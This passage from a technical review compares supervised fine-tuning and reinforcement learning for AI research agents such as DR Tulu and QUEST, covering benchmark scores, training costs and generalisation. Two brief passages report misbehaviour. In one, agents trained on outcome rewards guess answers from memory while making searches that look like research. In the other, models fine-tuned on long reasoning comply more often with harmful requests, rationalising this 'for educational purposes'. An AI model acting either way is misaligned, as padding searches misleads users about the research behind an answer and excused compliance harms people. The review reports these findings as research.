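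RL raised DR Tulu's scores much faster on some benchmarks than on others. After 1,000 training steps, the model had gained 13.5 of its eventual 16.0 points on ScholarQA-CS2, but only 1.1 of 6.4 on DeepResearch Bench and 4.1 of 14.7 on HealthBench. A builder who stopped there would have concluded that RL barely helps with reports on general subjects. Shao and colleagues therefore call extended training crucial.

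The 3.3-point gain on short-answer questions is slightly surprising because the RL stage didn't include any. Most of the gain comes from WebWalkerQA, where the agent has to follow links through websites, and RL helped more there than SFT did. The gain on SimpleQA is too small to be meaningful with a sample of 1,000 questions. These scores appear to come from the 1,000-step checkpoint, the team's default for analyses. RL had raised long-form scores by 5.7 points at that checkpoint, which is a fairer comparison for the short-answer gain than the final long-form gain of 11.7 points.

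RL also recovered the citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2 that SFT had slightly lowered.

### Is the reward responsible for the gain?

A model can change during RL for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. Earlier work had found that Qwen models sometimes improve even with meaningless rewards, so Shao and colleagues ran a control with random rewards. Such a control can use the same questions, tools and training algorithm. In GRPO, random scores give good and bad rollouts positive advantages equally often, so the updates contain no information about which reports were better.

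The team compared this run with one that used fixed rubrics and one that used the final recipe's evolving rubrics, which a language model revises during training. Both rubric runs had a higher average score across HealthBench, ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench than the random run, so the content of the reward matters. The random run is the right baseline for estimating how much, because a comparison with the SFT checkpoint also counts any side effects of RL.

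About three-quarters of DR Tulu's early RL gain needed no stronger model in the reward, which suggests that RL did more than pass on a stronger judge's knowledge. The main run used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to score answers. After 1,000 steps, its long-form average was 59.6, a gain of 5.7 points over the SFT checkpoint. When Shao and colleagues gave both jobs to Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was built from, the average was 58.3, a gain of 4.4 points. However, this run still began from a model that had learned from GPT-5's sessions.

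### QUEST's stages pull in different directions

QUEST-35B has one more training stage than DR Tulu. Before SFT, its developers mid-trained the base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two supporting tasks. In about 300,000 examples, the model condenses a long research history into a structured summary that separates trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims. In about a million more, it extracts the information relevant to a given goal from a raw web page and ignores menus and advertisements. The developers already had all this data as a by-product of recording sessions.

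The table takes the final scores from *QUEST* and the earlier checkpoints' scores from their model cards. These cards are *QUEST 35B SFT* on Hugging Face and FriendliAI's copy of the card for the mid-trained and fine-tuned version.

| Benchmark | SFT only | Mid-training and SFT | Mid-training, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (reports) | 36.4 | 39.7 | 48.2 |
| LiveResearchBench (reports) | 64.7 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
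| Mind2Web 2 (answers with checked citations) | 26.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| GAIA (text questions) | 83.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | 39.5 | 39.7 | 37.2 |
| BrowseComp | 45.1 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 57.9 | 58.6 | 61.0 |
| WideSearch (broad collection of facts) | 61.1 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

Only the first four rows are safe to compare across all three columns. For the other four benchmarks, QUEST reports final scores on the full question sets but analyzes the training stages on smaller samples, such as 130 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. It isn't clear whether the scores in the model cards come from the full sets or the samples.

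SFT alone raised the untrained model's scores on every fact-seeking benchmark except BrowseComp-Plus, where the fine-tuned model tended to call tools that the test didn't allow. But SFT lowered the scores on both report benchmarks, whereas in DR Tulu it raised all four long-form scores.

The most likely reason is the difference in ability between student and teacher. DR Tulu's student started at 18.2 on DeepResearch Bench and learned from GPT-5, which scored 50.3 with the same tools. QUEST's teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, scores 40.5 on that benchmark. Its student fell to 36.4 after SFT, so it must have started above that, perhaps near or above the teacher's score. A student has little to gain from imitating reports no better than its own. This explanation is an inference, and it is weakened by the fact that GPT-5.2 polished the teacher's final reports before training, so the student was imitating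 something better than the teacher's raw output.

The mix of training data is a weaker explanation. About 77% of QUEST's SFT examples came from tasks with checkable answers, which could have weakened the model's report writing. But when Shao and colleagues removed the short-answer sessions from DR Tulu's SFT data, its long-form scores hardly changed.

QUEST's scores for the untrained base model on BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam were consistently lower than those Qwen's developers had published, even with the official tool-calling format and the same style of context management. The team then ran the untrained model in the QUEST harness so that all stages would be comparable. This is reasonable, but part of the SFT gain on fact-seeking tasks may therefore come from the model getting used to the harness.

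Mid-training added 3.4 points on both DeepResearch Bench and Mind2Web 2, and less than 1.5 points on every other benchmark. These two benchmarks depend heavily on combining and citing many pages, so it makes sense that practice in condensing and extracting helped most there. A third task, predicting the content of search results, helped when it was the only mid-training task but lowered overall performance when combined with the other two.

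### What RL gave QUEST and what it cost

RL raised the model's score by 8.5 points on DeepResearch Bench and by 2.7 on LiveResearchBench. The reward may explain the difference. For open-ended questions, QUEST scored reports on four criteria taken from DeepResearch Bench: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. The questions and the specific items under each criterion were new, so the reward didn't leak test answers. But RL trained the model to meet that benchmark's criteria, so LiveResearchBench is probably the better guide to how much reports improved in general.

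Human annotators also preferred reports from the finished agent, QUEST, to those from its teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch. In a blind test on 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, four annotators ranked reports from four systems, and QUEST's average rank was 2.29, compared with 3.79 for Tongyi DeepResearch (1 is best). The test covers the complete training recipe, so it can't isolate the effect of RL, but it makes it less likely that the higher scores merely reflect a judge model's bias.

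The losses on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. GAIA has only 103 text questions, so a fall of 2.4 points is two or three questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a fall of 2.5 points would be about three questions in a sample of 130 but more than 50 in the full set of 2,158. Both scores fell in the QUEST team's own comparison of stages. The model card copied by FriendliAI recommends the checkpoint from before RL for people who only need fact-seeking.

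*QUEST* suggests that the losses may have occurred because RL rewarded research behaviour, such as readable reports, and the model gave up some general reasoning ability. Both benchmarks need expert reasoning as well as search. Researchers call a loss of general capability from training a model towards preferred behaviour an alignment tax. The hypothesis is plausible, but DR Tulu is a partial counterexample, because RL on reports alone didn't lower any of its three short-answer scores, although none of those tests needs expert reasoning.

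### Why does RL move some BrowseComp scores and not others?

On a single benchmark, BrowseComp, the gain from RL ranged from zero to 10.9 percentage points across three agents. RL raised the score of WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 24.4% after SFT to 35.3%. DeepDive-9B, a smaller open search agent, improved only from 5.6% to 6.3%. QUEST-35B scored 45.5% both before and after RL.

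If each team ran all 1,266 questions once, two equally good checkpoints at DeepDive's level of accuracy would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance. DeepDive's 0.7-point gain could therefore be due to chance alone. WebSailor-V2's 10.9-point gain is about six times the typical chance difference at its level of accuracy.

The weaker agent might learn less because GRPO learns only from groups of rollouts with unequal rewards. With a right-or-wrong reward and eight rollouts per question, a model that succeeds 5.6% of the time would get such a group on about 37% of questions, while one that succeeds 24.4% of the time would get one on about 89%. The stronger model would have more than twice as many questions to learn from, and more successful searches to reinforce.

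The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the training questions are as hard as BrowseComp, and neither is true. If a weak model always solves a few easy questions and never solves the rest, it has even fewer mixed groups than calculated. Builders can also help a weaker model by choosing easier training questions. The agents also differ in more than their success rates. WebSailor-V2 has over three times as many parameters as DeepDive-9B, and its developers used both a simulated search environment and a managed live one to keep training stable.

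QUEST shows that a high starting score isn't enough. Its RL stage used 864 tasks with checkable answers and 269 open-ended ones. Its teacher had failed every attempt at the checkable tasks. Rubrics gave partial credit, so attempts at the same task could earn different rewards even when none fully succeeded. But the checkable tasks were very hard, part of the training went into reports, and the run lasted only 80 steps. DR Tulu's score on DeepResearch Bench had barely moved after 1,000 steps. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because a step can involve far more data in one system than in another, but a longer QUEST run might well have changed the BrowseComp result.

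### Does RL need a cold start?

RL can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. If an untrained model never writes a valid tool call, no rollout finds any evidence and every group has equal rewards. A cold start, a round of SFT before RL, gets the model to succeed on some attempts. It also teaches the model the format of tool calls and citations, so the model doesn't have to discover it by trial and error during RL.

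To test this for DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues ran the same RL recipe from different starting points for up to 4,000 steps and compared average scores on HealthBench, ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench. RL straight from Qwen3-8B dramatically improved on the untrained model, so SFT wasn't strictly necessary. But scores were higher when RL followed SFT on only 5% of the data, about 800 sessions, and that benefit lasted as training continued. Starting from SFT on the full dataset was better still.

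Search-R1 also skipped the cold start, but most of its questions need only a few searches and a short answer, so an untrained model will sometimes succeed by chance. That is less likely for a long report with citations, which can go wrong in many more ways.

*DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues, December 2026) provides the best evidence that demanding research tasks don't require a supervised fine-tuning stage. It trained Qwen3.5-4B with RL alone, using no sessions from a teacher. The model learned from general web search, financial filings and scientific literature in a local search environment. The resulting agent, DR-Tulu2-4B, averages 49.3 over ten benchmarks. It scores 44.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 45.5% for the QUEST model, which has about eight times as many parameters.

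Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), an AI-written summary of the developers' announcement, gives the untrained model's average as 30.8, which makes the gain 18.5 points. A separate comparison by Chen and colleagues supports a large effect. On live web searches across the three training domains, accuracy was 27.5% before training. RL without a cold start raised it to 35.4% when training used live search and to 38.2% when training used the local environment.

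QUEST-4B started from the same Qwen3.5-4B base as DR-Tulu2-4B but had only SFT. Chen and colleagues include it among the earlier open research agents, the strongest of which averaged 39.6 on their ten benchmarks, so DR-Tulu2-4B leads it by at least 9.7 points. The two agents had different training questions and very different amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using RL instead of SFT. It does show that a builder can skip teacher sessions and still do better than a published SFT recipe for the same small model.

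Chen and colleagues trained their model with "no distillation", but another model, acting as a research agent, helped create the training tasks. The agent explored a collection of documents, gathered information hidden from the model being trained, and wrote questions along with the means to check the answers. The model being trained never copied the agent's searches, but it did learn from the agent's choice of questions and criteria.

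### Do newer base models already have the cold start built in?

One explanation for the different results of DR Tulu and DR Tulu 2 is that newer base models can already use tools. Qwen3.5-4B's developers had already trained it to follow instructions, and Qwen3.5 models have an official tool-calling format. If that earlier training taught the model enough about searching, it served as a cold start, so the builder of the research agent didn't have to supply one.

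The evidence for this inference is indirect. QUEST applied its full recipe to both Qwen3-30B-A3B and the newer, slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The newer base led by 8.5 points on BrowseComp, 11.8 on GAIA and 12.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. On these three benchmarks, changing the base model made more difference than either mid-training or RL. On LiveResearchBench, however, the older base scored higher, at 74.1 against 68.2. The comparison shows that newer models can make better research agents, but not that their skill with tools is the reason.

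Tool format also seems to affect the results of RL. Zhao and colleagues' outcome-only RL took Qwen3-8B seven points higher when the model used its native tool format. A model that already knows the format can use more of its training to learn to search well.

But Qwen3-8B is also the base of DR Tulu, where a cold start clearly helped, so some familiarity with tool calls can't fully explain whether a model needs one. DR Tulu's agent also has to write long reports and attach citations to specific claims, and its SFT stage taught both. The two projects also differ in training questions, rewards and number of rollouts, any of which could matter more than the base model. A direct test would train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B with the same RL recipe, each with and without a cold start.

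DR Tulu 2 reached 49.3 without a cold start, but its result also leaves open whether one would have helped. With a cold start, it might have scored higher or reached the same score sooner. It might also have done worse, since SFT lowered QUEST's report scores when the base model was already strong. It makes sense for a builder with a recent base model to first measure how often the untrained model completes the training tasks. If it succeeds on a reasonable share of them, RL can start immediately. If it rarely produces a valid answer, DR Tulu's result suggests that collecting several hundred good sessions first would help.

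### Alternating SFT and RL

Training can alternate between SFT and RL, as it does for Iris, the pair of search agents that gained so much from context management. Between rounds of RL, Iris's developers fine-tune the model on its own short, successful attempts at questions it solves at most half the time.

Suppose the model solves a question in two of eight attempts, with 30 and 45 tool calls. If both meet the minimum number of calls, the model trains on the 30-call attempt. A question with six successes would be too easy to qualify, and one with no successes would provide no correct attempt to train on. The chosen attempts include the model's own misreadings and recoveries, which a teacher's attempts lack.

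Fine-tuning on such an attempt can quickly make an approach that works one time in four the model's usual one, which RL does only slowly. In GRPO, clipping limits how much a single batch can raise the probability of a rare success. SFT has no such limit and can train on the same session several times. It also does not train on the failed attempts, whereas GRPO can suppress the good first searches in them. An SFT round between RL rounds might restore some of the behavior that RL suppressed, although this is a prediction from how the two losses work.

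Like outcome rewards, the method can teach the model to guess, since some short successful attempts may be guesses. The minimum number of tool calls removes the most obvious cases, but an agent can make ten searches and still answer from memory. The method also depends on the model succeeding at least once, so unlike SFT on a teacher's sessions, it can't teach a skill that never appears in the model's own attempts.

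Iris-mini's score of 64.7% on BrowseComp without context management is well above those of QUEST-35B and WebSailor-V2, but the agents also differ in data and harness, so the gap doesn't measure how much alternating SFT and RL contributed. Measuring that would require a second run with the same base model, questions and total amount of training, but with all the SFT done before any RL.

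## What data, search access and computing does each approach need?

A prompted workflow needs a capable model, a harness and a set of test questions. It is cheap to start, but the builder has to repeat the tests for each new version of the prompts. A round of 100 questions costs $130 at the Ai2 ScholarQA pipeline's $1.30 per query. Supervised fine-tuning needs complete, good research sessions, so someone first has to pay for a strong model or a group of people to do the research. Reinforcement learning needs questions of the right difficulty, a way to score the answers, and a search engine that can handle up to millions of queries.

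The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much search and computing a method needs. QUEST used about 24,000 sessions for SFT and only 1,133 tasks for RL. But in RL, the model makes several new attempts each time a task comes up, and every attempt needs its own searches.

### Writing questions that take many searches

Some training questions come from real users. Shao and colleagues took about 5,000 of DR Tulu's RL questions from two collections of user queries, one general and one scientific, after a language model rated each query from 1 to 5. Another 4,000 came from a dataset that already included rubrics. But users' questions rarely come with known answers, so builders who want a right-or-wrong reward usually have a model write the questions.

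Developers usually create these questions by starting from the answer and working backwards, as OffSeeker does with its networks of obscure names. DeepDive and ASearcher, another open search agent, build their networks from offline copies of Wikipedia, while OpenSeeker follows links between web pages. The links make the questions hard because the agent has to identify one name or page before it can search for the next.

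Zhou and colleagues also instruct the question-writing model to hide obvious clues. It must replace exact dates with ranges such as "the 1970s", describe well-known people and places without naming them, and avoid superlatives that a search engine could look up directly. Their prompts use the web server Nginx as a sample entry, with facts such as its release in 2004 and its Russian creator, Igor Sysoev. A question that named Sysoev would take one search to answer. Asking for a web server that a Russian developer released in the 2000s removes the best search terms, but a strong model would still answer it from memory, so the pipeline favours obscure names.

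Vague clues can easily leave a question with more than one correct answer. Suppose a question has 10,000 candidate answers and three independent clues, each of which fits one candidate in 50. The expected number of wrong candidates that fit all three is $10{,}000/50^3 = 0.08$, so about 92% of such questions have a single answer. If the model loosens each clue to fit one candidate in 20, the expected number rises to 1.25, and only about 29% have a single answer.

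The screening tests for Iris and OpenSeeker can miss a second valid answer, because the evidence they give to the strong model supports only the intended one. An agent that finds the other answer then scores zero even though its research was good.

RL also needs questions that the current model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Finding these questions uses up searches too. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions, with 15 searches per attempt, would take 1.2 million searches. The builder may have to repeat the process as the model improves.

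### Why RL needed 200 times as many GPU-hours

Shao and colleagues report how much computing each of DR Tulu's two training stages used. The running times below are the GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs.

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16,000 sessions | About 9,000 questions |
| Other models used | GPT-5 to do the research | GPT-4.1 to write rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini to score answers |
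| H100 GPUs | 8 | 16 |
| GPU-hours | 136 | 27,000 |
| Running time | 17 hours | About 70 days |
| Gain in long-form average | 22.0 points | 11.7 points |

SFT is fast because the sessions already exist, so a GPU can process all the tokens in a session in parallel. In RL, the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time and wait for search results. It makes several attempts per question before each update.

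At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the SFT stage cost $272 and the RL stage cost $54,000. The SFT figure excludes GPT-5's fees, which were probably much larger. If each session cost $0.25, the 16,000 that passed the filters would have cost $4,000, and the team also paid for the ones it discarded. The RL figure covers only the final run, not the scoring fees or earlier experiments.

### Search fees on the live web

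Zhou and colleagues measured search fees by running GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They also estimated the fees for other agents, assuming $1 per 1,000 searches and usually 15 searches per task.

| RL training | Search fees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test run by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps | About $350 | Measured |
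| ASearcher-v1 | Over $360 | Estimated, with 3.5 searches per task |
| WebExplorer | Over $2,918 | Estimated, with 15 searches per task |
| DeepDive | Over $4,300 | Estimated, with 15 searches per task |
| DR Tulu | About $5,000 | Reported by its developers |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced the second version of its DR Tulu agent in December 2026. According to the announcement, *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a single attempt at a research task often takes more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate about 10 million. An estimate based on 15 searches per task would be far too low for such a run.

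OffSeeker ran no searches while it trained, so Zhou and colleagues put its search fees at zero, but its teacher searched the web to record the sessions. One attempt at each of the 66,000 questions, with an average of 11.2 tool calls, would take about 740,000 calls. If all of these were paid searches, they would cost $740, more than twice as much as the 50-step RL test. The saving comes from reuse, because a builder pays for recorded sessions once and can train any number of models on them, while every RL run on the live web has to search again.

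For DR Tulu, search fees were less than a tenth of the estimated $54,000 for GPUs. Live search also causes delays because RL sends many searches at once, which can exceed the search service's rate limit. Beyond that limit, extra GPUs don't make training faster. Tool failures seem to be less of a problem, since Shao and colleagues found that DR Tulu kept improving even after extended training with a tool that consistently returned errors.

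### A local web built around the questions

DR Tulu 2 avoids these fees and limits by training in a simulated search environment, which is a local collection of pages with its own search engine. Chen and colleagues build the questions, answer checks and collection together, using a framework called DR-Anything.

The process starts with documents on a subject, such as financial filings, and a set of seeds. A seed can be a name, a fact, a user's query or a document users have clicked on. From each seed, a research agent writes a question and a way to check the answer. The framework then simulates the searches an agent would probably try, fetches matching pages from the web once, and adds them to the local collection. A hundred seeds can be enough to build an environment, and Ai2 reports that as few as 100 questions improved an agent's performance on a new kind of research task.

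Many of the added pages don't contain the answer, which makes the environment more realistic. Suppose the agent has to find how a company's debt changed between two annual filings. If the collection held only those two filings, almost any query would find them. On the real web, the same query also brings up filings from other years, news stories and pages about companies with similar names. The agent has to practise telling these apart and rewriting queries that return the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that, with the same training questions, a collection expanded this way gave better results than a fixed one such as Wikipedia. Better coverage may also explain part of the improvement, since missing evidence weakens RL in fixed copies of Wikipedia.

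The simulated environment reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average time each attempt waited for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8. These figures don't include GPUs, the model calls to write the questions, or the scoring of answers. If the GPU bill were as large as DR Tulu's, eliminating search fees would lower the total by less than a tenth, so the shorter waits could be worth more than the savings on fees.

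Cheap local search also makes it affordable to train agents on longer attempts. According to Ai2, earlier open agents trained with contexts of at most 64,000 tokens, and some could make only 10 tool calls per attempt. DR-Tulu2-4B trained with a 128,000-token context and up to 150 calls per attempt.

### Does local practice prepare an agent for the live web?

An agent trained on a local collection might learn habits that work only there. Chen and colleagues tested for this by comparing local and live training, and the locally trained agent was 2.8 points more accurate on the live web than the agent trained live.

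This is good evidence against a large gap in general web search, finance and science, the three areas they tested, but weak evidence that simulation is better, because two teams' runs of the Search-R1 recipe differed by just as much.

Chen and colleagues, citing Wan and colleagues (2026), note that in earlier work agents trained on ready-made local collections often did worse than those trained with live search. The results are compatible if the problem lies in the collection rather than in local search itself. A general collection may lack the pages that a question needs or the misleading ones that a live search would return, and DR-Anything adds both. It is not yet known how long such a collection stays useful as the web changes.

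Models that trained with a weaker local search engine searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than models that trained with a stronger engine, one that matches queries to pages by meaning. A likely reason is that a strong engine often finds the right page on the first try, so the agent gets little practice at writing a second query. The engine can't be too weak, though, because if it never finds the evidence, there is nothing to reward. This result applies only to training. Better search still helps when the agent is in use. For example, better passage ranking raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score on BrowseComp-Plus by about eight points.

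### What each question costs afterwards

Training is a one-off expense, but a research agent also costs money every time it runs. Most of the tokens it uses are input, because the harness sends the whole session back to the model at each step. If every step adds $k$ tokens, a session of $T$ steps uses

$$k + 2k + \dots + Tk = \frac{k\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per step and 27 steps, that is 756,000 tokens, although the context never exceeds 54,000.

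Real agents use similar amounts. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Oldridge (2026) measured an agent that searches a document collection in a ReAct loop. The agent averaged 764,100 input tokens, 5,800 output tokens and 107.4 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 seconds for a standard search. It scored 8.7 points higher on a standard measure of how well the top ten results are ranked. At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each query would cost about $0.82, including $0.76 for input. Many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, which can lower the cost considerably.

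A small trained model costs less per query mainly because each token is cheaper. Shao and colleagues estimate that DR Tulu costs about $0.002 per query, compared with $0.03 for Tongyi DeepResearch and $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research. These estimates are for ScholarQA-CS2, where 90% of DR Tulu's tool calls go to a free search service for scientific papers. On DeepResearch Bench, more than half go to web search and browsing, so its fees are higher, though still less than a tenth of Tongyi DeepResearch's. OpenAI's $1.80 is the price customers pay for a finished service, while DR Tulu's $0.002 covers only model and tool use.

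### When does training pay for itself?

Let $F$ be the cost of training, $c_0$ the cost per query of the alternative, and $c_1$ the cost per query of the trained agent. Training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_0 - c_1}$$

queries. For DR Tulu, 27,136 GPU-hours at $2 and $5,000 in search fees give $F \approx \$59{,}300$, and $c_1$ is $0.0018. This leaves out salaries, failed runs, and fees for the teacher and the judge.

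| Alternative | Cost per query | Long-form average (DR Tulu: 65.6) | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | $1.80 | 64.9 | 33,000 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA pipeline with Claude Sonnet | $1.30 | 57.7 | 46,000 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | $0.03 | 50.0 | 2.1 million |

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Adding $200,000 for salaries raises it from 33,000 queries to 144,000. If the price of the commercial agent fell to $0.18 per query, it would be about 330,000 queries even without salaries.

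DR Tulu's cost per query is based on the market price for Qwen3-8B, which providers serve to many customers on shared hardware. A team with its own trained model may instead have to rent a GPU around the clock, which costs $48 a day at $2 an hour. At 100 queries a day, that adds $0.48 to each query. Breaking even with OpenAI Deep Research would then take about 45,000 queries, or 15 months at that rate.

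SFT alone pays for itself much sooner. A team that spent $272 on GPUs and the assumed $4,000 on GPT-5's sessions would break even with OpenAI Deep Research after about 2,400 queries at the market price for hosting. But the SFT version of DR Tulu averages 53.9 on the long-form benchmarks, 11 points below OpenAI's agent.

For many builders, the cheapest way to get a trained agent is to use an existing one. Both versions of DR Tulu are free to download, along with their training data and code. A new training run should improve on existing agents enough to justify its cost, for example on a company's private documents or in a field that their training questions didn't cover.

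## Do the learned skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks and tools?

An agent used in a new field faces out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from its training data in subject, task type, tools or instructions. The best-known claim about such tasks is that SFT tends to memorise its training data, while RL learns rules that still work when the task changes (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*).

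### A card game and a walk through the city

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to write an equation that equals 24, using the number on each of four cards once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. The model names turns by compass direction in training ("northeast") and by relative direction in the test ("slightly left"). The prompt always states the current rule.

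The team gave the model a round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute for each. They also tested changes in appearance, such as red cards after training on black ones. In the table, the direction rows show the percentage of single moves that were correct, and the other rows show the percentage of tasks completed.

| Change between training and test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
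|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised all six scores, while SFT lowered them all. But RL's gain on the new card values was only about three points, and it depended on feedback from a checking program, which the model could use to revise its equation. RL improved the score on these values by 0.48 points with one attempt per game and by 5.99 points with ten.

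RL also needed SFT first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling responses that earned no useful reward, and every run failed. But when RL started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it couldn't recover the lost performance. The comparison is therefore between a lot of SFT and a moderate amount followed by RL, and many research agents are already trained the second way.

The 1.3% score on relative directions is far below what random guessing would get, which suggests that the model still chose the correct turns but gave its answers in the old words.

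### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their models learned from moves labelled "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed the moves, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT, neither of the two models solved any of the renamed puzzles.

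The team then built a fake version of the test in which the prompt called for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. The Qwen model scored 93%, close to its 98% on ordinary puzzles. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had been identical in every training example.

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. In each example, they assigned random words to the four moves and stated the meanings in the prompt, so the model had to read the prompt. They also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban, with the three renamed versions averaged.

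| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 90% | 67% | 10% | 0% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles, while worked reasoning helped with both. SFT that combined the two methods beat RL on every reported measure of success.

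This is strong evidence that SFT can do more than memorise, but weaker evidence that it can replace RL. The worked reasoning came from another Qwen model that the team had already trained with RL on the same tasks. The RL run may also have been a weak baseline, since with Llama it solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. Even so, on card games with five cards instead of four, Llama scored 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

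### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found that SFT can seem to generalise poorly if models are tested too early in training. They fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the models scored lower than before fine-tuning on following instructions and answering open questions, but after eight passes they scored higher.

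Repetition mattered more than the number of distinct examples. Qwen3-14B scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after eight passes over 2,500 examples, but 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Both runs used 640 updates of the same size.

The solutions in the training data also made a large difference. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores after full training on different datasets.

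| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics, long worked reasoning with checked answers | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the exploratory reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| The same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| An arithmetic game with long worked reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

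In Countdown, the game in the last row, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so it is very similar to the card game that Chu and colleagues used. SFT on their card game didn't carry over even to new card values, whereas SFT on Countdown improved performance in programming and science. The models differ too, but the long reasoning probably explains much of the contrast, because it contains methods that are useful elsewhere, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back.

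A model has to be capable enough to learn those methods. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly after training on the mathematics data, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data gained little or got worse on every benchmark. The small model also kept writing very long responses, which suggests it had copied the length of the reasoning more than the method.

Unwanted habits can carry over too. After training on long mathematical reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Ren and colleagues found rationalisations for complying, such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% before training.

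They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't regard this as a general advantage, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO depends heavily on the design of the reward. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images, still accepts that RL generalizes better but proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT data.

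The models in these experiments played games, followed street directions or solved problems from memory, and never had to search for evidence or cite it. The results show what can go wrong in SFT and how to prevent it, but not how large the effect is in a research agent.

### Five environments for agents

Agents face an extra difficulty, because a new environment can change the available actions and the feedback as well as the task. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied this with GRPO and Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used five text-based environments:

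- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches and clicks
- SearchQA, which has questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, where the agent crafts items as in the video game Minecraft
- ALFWorld, which has household tasks such as heating or cleaning objects
- BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid and picks things up

Skills carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones within the same environment. Tasks counted as easy or hard depending on how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them before training. Training it only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The gain was much smaller in SearchQA, the environment closest to research. Training on easy questions there raised the score on hard ones from 10.4% to 21.1%, and even training on hard questions raised it to only 27.0%.

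Skills carried over much less between environments. Each row of the table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after training in one environment, with its score in that environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
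| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained an average of 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments.

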